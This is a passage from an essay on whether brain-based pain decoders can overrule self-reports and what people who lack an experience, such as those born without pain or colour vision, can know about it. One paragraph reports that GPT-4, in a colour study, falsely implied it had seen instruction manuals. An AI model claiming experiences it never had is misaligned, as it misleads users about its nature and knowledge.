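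Some researchers use adult observers as a substitute for self-report. In *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, a specialist in newborn medicine, an expert on facial expressions and a senior nurse each watched 30-second videos of newborns and scored their pain from 0 to 10. Their scores agreed well, with a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. But all three could still be wrong, for instance if some babies in pain lie still. Facial expression is an uncertain guide even in adults. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that earlier pain signatures could not predict the faces people made in response to painful heat. A decoder trained on faces and one trained on ratings may therefore well measure different things.

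### Overruling a report

Pauen also argues that other evidence can show a person's report about their own experience to be false. His example is Anton's syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. They hold out the wrong hand to a doctor who offers the left, and describe a tie that the doctor is not wearing. Their visual cortex is badly damaged, and they usually claim to see what anyone would expect to find in such a room. The best explanation is that they are blind and are unknowingly making things up.

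In other cases, Pauen favors the report. Badly wounded people under great stress sometimes say that they feel no pain, and he thinks they are probably right, because mechanisms in the spinal cord can stop the signals from reaching the brain. He asks which explanation best accounts for everything known about the case, including how the misleading evidence came about, rather than always favoring one kind of evidence.

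Critics can object that doctors know what damage to the visual cortex does only because other patients have reported going blind. Pauen accepts this and sees no contradiction in relying on most reports while rejecting a few. Mckilliam thinks the objection needs a fuller answer and calls the question of how a measure derived from reports can count against reports the "primacy worry".

Mckilliam develops the answer through the work of Matthias Michel. Michel's abstract for *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, a paper on the scale that Overgaard helped to invent, raised the "problem of coordination", which is how to know that a procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. In 2023 Michel argued that researchers can solve this problem without a perfect measure, by using one imperfect measure to find errors in another. He compared this to a well-known experiment in which someone keeps one hand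 in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer shows a single temperature, and it is reasonable to rely on the thermometer.

Mckilliam doubts that this example answers the primacy worry. The water feels different to each hand, and people know that one bucket of water does not have two temperatures, so they can tell that the sensations are unreliable before anyone looks at the thermometer. Someone who says "that doesn't hurt" has not made a similar contradiction. Researchers also cannot assume that two people feel the same pain from the same stimulus.

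So Mckilliam changes the example to a person who dips a hand into one bucket and finds it cold, then dips it into a second and finds it much warmer, while a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The two sensations don't conflict, since the buckets could differ in temperature. But feelings of warmth and the expansion of liquids agree so often that they very probably have a common cause, temperature. If nothing seems to be wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that the sensations were misleading. A thermometer reading can therefore justify rejecting a sensation, even though sensations first gave people reason to trust thermometers.

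Mckilliam calls this natural kind reasoning and applies it to consciousness as follows. Researchers start by treating reports as a fallible guide, then look for behaviour and brain processes that accompany the reports so regularly that a single underlying mechanism is the best explanation. When a report conflicts with the other evidence, they use what they know about that mechanism to decide which to believe.

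His main example is mental imagery. Some people say they cannot picture things in their mind at all. Imagining green stripes makes most people more likely to see green first when each eye is then shown a different pattern, but this effect is almost absent in people who report no imagery. They also show a weaker bodily reaction to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures, and their pupils do not respond to imagined brightness. If someone claimed to have vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, and the researchers could find no fault in the tests, it would be reasonable to conclude that the person was mistaken.

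The opposite case, in which someone denies having imagery but shows all its effects, is harder. They might be wrong about their experience, or their brain might be processing images unconsciously. Mckilliam thinks further research could settle which. Similarly, if a patient says "nothing hurts" but the decoder returns "in pain", the report might be mistaken, or there might be nociception without pain. The decoder cannot distinguish the two unless researchers already know how its pattern differs between them, and to learn that, they need some people whose pain they can establish in another way.

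Mckilliam's method therefore answers the primacy worry in principle, but its usefulness for pain depends on whether pain has a single mechanism. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, but existing pain decoders have trouble with expectation, facial expression and differences between people, which suggests that "pain" may involve several mechanisms that usually work together.

### Tests that cannot fail

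A decoder that could overrule every report would also create a problem for research. In *Falsification and Consciousness* (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel analysed what happens when scientists test a theory of consciousness. Let *o* stand for all the data from an experiment. The theory uses some of the data, usually recordings of the brain, to predict which experiences the subject could be having. Call this set pred(*o*). The experimenters use some of the data, usually reports or other behaviour, to infer which experience the subject is actually having. Call this inf(*o*), the inference function. The result counts against the theory if the inferred experience is not one of those it predicts, or

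inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*)

Self-report can test a theory that people are in pain whenever their brains are in state N. If a volunteer is in N and says that nothing hurts, the experimenters infer that there is no pain, which counts against the theory. But if the experimenters replace self-report with a decoder that detects N, they will infer pain in exactly the cases where the theory predicts it. No result could then count against the theory, so its agreement with the results would not be evidence for it.

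Kleiner and Hoel showed that complete independence between prediction and inference is also a problem. Suppose the prediction depends only on a system's inner workings and the inference only on its outward behaviour. Then it may be possible to replace the inner workings with different ones that produce the same behaviour. For instance, one could replace a network whose signals travel in loops with one whose signals travel only forwards. If the theory links experience to the loops, its prediction changes while the inference stays the same, so the theory must be wrong about at least one of the two systems.

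Nobody can swap the workings of a human brain in this way, so pain research is unlikely to meet the second difficulty. The first is a real danger. It would arise, for example, if researchers discarded every rating that disagreed with their decoder and then tested the decoder on the rest. To avoid it, they have to test the decoder against evidence of pain that played no part in its design. This evidence could be something other than a report, such as whether a patient's heart rate settles after a painkiller, or whether someone who is free to choose avoids the stimulus. But these signs have the same ambiguity between pain and nociception, and reports first gave people reason to connect them with pain.

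### Is the dependence permanent?

Thermometers no longer depend on anyone's sense of warmth, partly because physics now has a theory of temperature that explains why liquids expand when heated, why things feel warm, and why touch is sometimes a poor guide to temperature. A comparable theory of pain would explain why a certain brain process hurts, or at least why it makes people say that it does, and why patients on morphine mind their pain less. Researchers could then tell from the mechanism when a report was likely to be mistaken, and reports would be one source of evidence among several. At present they have many correlations but no such theory, so they still rely mostly on reports.

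Even a good theory might not free pain from reports entirely. If every thermometer reading conflicted with how warm something felt to everyone, people could conclude that their senses were at fault, as they do when metal feels colder than wood in the same room. Suppose instead that a decoder returned "in pain" for thousands of calm, attentive people who all said that nothing hurt, showed no wish to avoid the stimulus, and never changed their minds. It would be very hard to believe the decoder, even though, as Pauen could fairly reply, a report is only a judgment about a pain and any judgment can be wrong. If all the reports and behaviour indicated no pain, nothing would be left to connect the decoder's pattern with pain.

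So Overgaard and Sandberg are wrong about precision, at least as a general rule. A decoder can be more accurate than any particular report, because random errors cancel out and because researchers can use known stimuli and mechanisms to find some of the errors that everyone shares. To that extent, the decoder depends on reports only because it was built from them. But Overgaard and Sandberg, like Chalmers, are right that researchers need reports to establish that the decoder measures pain at all. That need will last at least until there is a theory of why brain processes hurt, and some of it may be permanent, because researchers can overrule individual reports but not all of them at once.

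For a doctor whose patient cannot communicate, the more urgent question is whether a decoder trained on healthy volunteers works on an injured brain. The best available check would be to test it on patients who are nearly as disabled but can still answer, such as people with locked-in syndrome who look up for "yes". If its readings matched their reports of when they were in pain, the doctor would have better reason to trust it for a patient who cannot answer.

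## What people who have never had an experience can know about it

Even a decoder that worked perfectly on injured brains would return only a phrase such as "in pain". Georgiev thinks the phrase would be an empty label or shorthand for electrical impulses to a doctor who has never felt pain. The deaf observer and Mary are imaginary, but a few people are born unable to feel pain, and many more are born blind or without colour vision, so psychologists can test what they know.

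### Three things a person can know

Someone who has never seen red could know three things about it. They could know how to use the word correctly, for example by knowing that blood is red, that a thought has no colour, and that nobody can tell a shirt's colour by touching it. They could know how seeing red resembles and differs from other experiences, for example that red looks more like orange than like green. Or they could know what it is like to see red.

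A test of one kind of knowledge may reveal little about the others. General knowledge can also confuse the results. A sighted person who has never heard of axolotls does not know that many of them are pink, but still understands "pink".

### Judging a pain without having felt one

People with congenital insensitivity to pain can injure themselves badly without feeling it. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied how twelve patients with the condition judge other people's pain. The patients had a hereditary disease of the small nerve fibres that usually carry pain signals from the body, so the fault lay outside the brain. *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post that quotes the paper, reports that they did not grimace, pull away or show any discomfort when researchers pricked, pressed and pinched them or exposed their skin to temperatures of 0 and 50°C.

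The patients and a larger control group rated, from 1 to 10, how much pain other people would feel in various situations, such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They also judged pain from facial expressions. Finally, they watched clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on their back and a gymnast falling from a bar, and rated how much each one hurt. The clips contained no cries or visible expressions of pain.

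The patients' ratings of the described situations did not differ from the control group's, and they were about as likely to see pain in a face. But they rated the accidents in the clips significantly lower, disagreed more with each other about them, and found them less upsetting.

Both groups also completed a questionnaire on emotional empathy, the tendency to share what other people feel, and had similar scores. Among the patients, those with more empathy judged other people's pain to be greater, whether they were looking at faces or accidents. The control group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people do not need a normal experience of pain to perceive it in others. They added that people without that experience might greatly underestimate pain when there are few emotional cues, unless they have enough empathy to make up for it.

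These results count against Georgiev's view that a word for an experience someone has never had must be either an empty label to them or shorthand for brain recordings. The patients could not have been using "pain" as shorthand for brain recordings, because nobody gave them any. If the word had been empty to them, they could not have rated the situations much as everyone else did. Their ratings show that they can use the word correctly and compare pains by strength. The tests did not cover other comparisons, such as whether a burn feels more like a cut or a bruise, and they did not measure whether the patients knew what pain is like.

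The patients may have rated the clips lower because they understood pain less well, or because they had less information about the injuries shown. People hear a lot about pain at the dentist but little about how much a particular fall from a gymnastics bar hurts. The patients' own histories may also have misled them, since a person who has felt fine after many bad falls may expect others to feel fine too. With only twelve patients, the study could have missed small differences in the other two tests.

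Paralysis hides any sign of pain, so the patient in the hospital is more like the people in the clips than like the faces. A doctor who had never felt pain might therefore underestimate how much the broken hip hurts, and would have more reason than most to want a good pain decoder.

### Grief as a substitute for pain

In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned the brains of 13 people with congenital insensitivity to pain and 13 controls while they looked at painful facial expressions and bodily injuries. (*Peut-on partager une douleur que l'on n'a jamais éprouvée ?* (2009), a press release from the French medical research institute Inserm, says the injuries were shown in photographs, while other summaries mention videos.) The images activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both groups (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*).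 Researchers had often taken activity in these regions to mean that observers were simulating the pain with their own pain circuits, but that explanation is hard to apply to people who have never felt pain.

More activity in these regions went with more physical arousal only in the controls. In the patients, but not the controls, higher empathy scores went with more activity in regions along the middle of the brain that help people take someone else's perspective. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, identifies these midline regions as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex.

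Danziger's team suggested that the shared activity reflected how distressing the images were. The insula and mid-cingulate cortex also respond to grief and social exclusion, and Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on such experiences to empathise with physical pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that the patients relied on more deliberate perspective-taking, and that the two regions respond to anything that attracts attention. The scans cannot show whether the patients knew what pain is like, but they offer some clues about how people might judge pain without having felt it.

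If the patients did draw on grief, defenders of the acquaintance objection have a good reply to the 2006 study. People who cannot feel pain have still felt grief, fear, nausea and loneliness, so they know what it is like to suffer. They may understand "pain" through those experiences, and their success would then be no evidence that someone who had never had an unpleasant experience could understand it.

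A few may even have felt pain itself. *Tension type headache as unique pain* (2009) describes a woman with the condition whose only physical pain in her life was a headache after her brother died. The case suggests that the brain can still produce pain when a person has a disease of the nerves in the body.

This reply makes the objection more plausible, but also much weaker. If grief can help someone understand pain, a doctor who has never felt pain can still learn something from the word on the screen. The reply is also difficult to test with pain, because nobody reaches adulthood without any unpleasant experiences. It is easier to test with colour, because someone blind from birth has never had an experience much like seeing red.

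### Marigolds and polar bears

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could teach a blind person what light and colour are. He argued that a blind person could learn to say that marigolds are yellow but might think that "yellow" described their texture (cited in Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*).

Locke underestimated what blind people learn. In a 1985 study, a blind four-year-old called Kelli knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults also distinguish among words for seeing, and among words for light, much as sighted adults do. For example, they know that staring lasts longer than peeking and that a flash is brighter than a glow. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) quote a definition of "to notice" that distinguishes it from merely having something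 in view, with the example of sitting in a rocking chair without noticing its colour.

According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. So people can learn at least some of how colour experiences relate to each other without having any of them.

Kim and colleagues tested a different kind of knowledge, about how particular animals look. Twenty adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles of animals with a similar shape, skin texture or colour. The researchers measured how closely the two groups' sorting agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. They also calculated how easy each feature was to describe, based on how few words sighted people used for their piles and how often they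 chose the same words.

| Feature | Agreement between the two groups | Average agreement of a blind person with the sighted group | Average agreement of a sighted person with the sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, and pigs and flamingos as pink. The blind group didn't sort the animals by colour. This was surprising, because colour was the easiest feature to describe. If blind people had learned about animals mainly by remembering what sighted people told them, they should have known more about colour than shape.

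Kim and colleagues think that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, for example that a pigeon has feathers because it is a bird. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since knowing that a swan is a bird doesn't tell you that it is white. The blind participants' mistakes fit this explanation. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. The same reasoning could also be more accurate than sight. Just over half the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said that they have skin, because a shark's scales are too fine to see easily.

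Kim and colleagues could not rule out another explanation, based on an idea of Locke's. Blind people know shapes by touch, so if they are told that an animal is round, they can connect the word with something they have felt. If they are told that polar bears are white, they can only connect one word with another, which might make facts about colour harder for them to remember. Even if this is right, it shows only that lacking an experience makes some facts harder to learn. A blind person who does not know that polar bears are white may understand "white" as well as one who does.

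### Why a fairy-tale book has many colours

Researchers later asked people about the reasons behind colours, which is a better test of how well they understand the words. In an early report, Yazzolino, Aheimer and colleagues describe asking 20 blind and 20 sighted adults about the colours of natural things and manufactured objects. The blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why, according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). Their intuitions about manufactured objects were also similar to those of sighted people. For example, they thought two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society adds that they could make such inferences about completely new objects.

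Marina Bedny, who led the research, thinks these results contradict Locke, because talking to people seems to convey a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys isolated facts. In her group's studies, only about half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various objects have. Having many colours serves a purpose for half the objects, such as fairy-tale books and fruit candies, but not for the rest, such as instruction manuals and painkillers. Both groups guessed more colours for the first kind, by a statistically similar amount. A blind participant's guesses correlated with those of the sighted group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant. Sighted people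 often mentioned books they owned, while one blind person explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

That person could use colour words correctly and explain what colours do, so the words meant something to them. But the task was to say how many colours an object has and why, which a person could do without knowing what any colour looks like. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, a 2026 paper on how blind and sighted people search their memory for words, also reviews evidence that the two groups differ. Blind people vary more in how they group colours, apparently depending on how they have come across the words. Colour affects sighted people's judgements of how similar foods are, but not blind people's. This may mean that blind people know the facts about colour but have less use for them.

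The wording of a question can also affect which kind of knowledge it measures. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted participants gave similar answers when asked how much "people" experience various objects through each sense. In another study, which asked how much "you" can experience what a word names by hearing it, deaf participants gave lower ratings than hearing participants. A deaf person can know that thunder is audible to most people but not to themselves.

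### What language alone can teach

Some of these researchers have compared blind people with computer models trained only on text. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) found that the patterns in which words occur together are enough to predict which adjectives both blind and sighted people associate with colours, such as "hot" with red. Most of the information came from indirect connections, in which two words tend to appear alongside the same other words, so a reader can pick up the association without being told that red is hot.

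Hauptman and colleagues gave their task to a text-only version of GPT-4, a language model that is now several years old. Its guesses correlated with those of both blind and sighted people at about 0.5. But its explanation for one guess about instruction manuals falsely implied that it had seen some: "Most I've seen usually have a base color".

For defenders of acquaintance, this is a good example of talking sensibly about colour without knowing what colours look like. Blind people's understanding need not be equally limited. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people, unlike language models, have senses such as touch and hearing. They know what it is like to perceive something, even if not what it is like to see it. Still, the comparison shows that using colour words correctly, and even knowing how colours are related, is poor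 evidence that someone knows what seeing a colour is like.

### A vision scientist who saw no colour

Knut Nordby, a researcher on human vision who was born without colour vision, knew much more about colour than most people who can see it. His *Vision in a Complete Achromat* describes seeing the world in shades of grey. Red looked nearly black, and yellow looked light grey. As a child he put his red and black blocks in the same pile, and he coloured the sky yellow or pink until he gave up colouring.

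People entertained themselves by asking him the colours of their ties and skirts, so he memorised the colours of his own clothes and worked out rules for guessing others. Very dark glass, for example, was usually cobalt blue, and slightly lighter glass was usually bottle green. With these rules he convinced some people that he could see colours. He could also read the hidden numbers in some tests for colour blindness by tilting the page, because the inks reflected light differently. Covering the page with glossy film prevented this.

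Nordby used colour names well enough to fool people. He had studied the physics of colour and the physiology of colour vision, but he wrote that "nothing of this can help me to understand the true nature of colours". He had also learned from art history what colours mean to people, and that did not help him either.

Nordby is probably the closest real person to Mary, and his testimony supports the claim that someone can know how to use the word for an experience, and know the science behind it, without knowing what the experience is like. But this is only one person's opinion of his own understanding, and Dennett could reply that Nordby knew far less than every physical fact. His account is also compatible with the ability hypothesis, whose supporters could say that he lacked the ability to recognise and imagine colours and described this as a failure to understand their nature.

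Nordby's case is also a problem for the reply about grief. He had seen light and dark all his life, but this did not tell him what red is like. If seeing grey is not similar enough to seeing red, it is unclear why grief should be similar enough to a burn. The best answer is probably that pain has two parts, its unpleasantness and its particular sensation. Grief and a burn are both unpleasant, so someone who has felt only grief may know how bad a burn is without knowing how it stings. Some patients on morphine still feel pain but mind it less, which gives some reason to separate the two parts.

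On this view, a doctor who has never felt pain but has suffered in other ways would understand the part of pain that matters most for deciding whether to give a painkiller. The doctor would be missing something closer to what Nordby was missing about red.

People with normal vision could understand Nordby's experience more easily than he could understand theirs. He suggested that they could get a first idea of it by watching a black-and-white film. They have already seen shades of grey, so they can imagine the colours gone, though they would also have to allow for his blurred vision and his difficulty with bright light. This fits Mandik's point that having had a relevantly similar experience should be enough to know what another is like.

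### Evidence that could change the argument

The studies of pain and colour are evidence against the claim that words for an experience mean nothing to people who have never had it. None of the tests measured whether such people know what the experience is like, so the studies leave open the more limited claim that they do not.

A better test would involve someone having the experience for the first time. Suppose surgeons gave a person born blind normal colour vision and showed them unlabelled patches of red, orange and green, all equally bright. Someone who knew how colours are related could work out that the odd one out was green. But if they could tell at first sight which of the other two was red, without any clues, that would be strong evidence that they had known what red looks like before seeing it. The acquaintance objection would then be wrong about colour, and Dennett would have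 been right to think that Mary could recognise a trick banana.

Something similar has happened with pain, though not in a controlled test. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Case Report*, describe a woman with congenital insensitivity to pain who developed signs of nerve pain after breaking her pelvis. She rated its strength on a numerical scale, and the revised report discusses what "pain" means when someone like her uses the word. But she knew she was injured, so she could have called the new feeling pain because of its cause. To learn more from such a case, researchers would need a record of what the person expected pain to be like, and would need to know whether the person could distinguish pain from other unfamiliar sensations without knowing its cause.

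Other results would count against the view that people can learn the full meaning of "pain" from its public use or its causal role. Suppose people who cannot feel pain practised rating the pain in hundreds of accident clips, and after each one were told how much the injured person had said it hurt. If they still judged new clips less accurately than people who can feel pain and had practised as much, and had no other difficulty in learning, then using the word correctly would seem to depend partly on having felt pain. If they caught up, the lower ratings in the 2006 study were probably due to a lack of practice.

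A first experience of pain would be a problem for the ability hypothesis if it corrected a definite belief. Suppose a woman knows everything about the causes and effects of pain, expects it to feel like severe nausea, and then discovers that she was wrong. She has learned a fact as well as gained an ability. Lewis could answer that she learned only how pain compares with nausea, which other people could have told her. The belief would count against him only if it were about something that no such comparison could convey, and she might then be unable to tell the researchers what the belief was.
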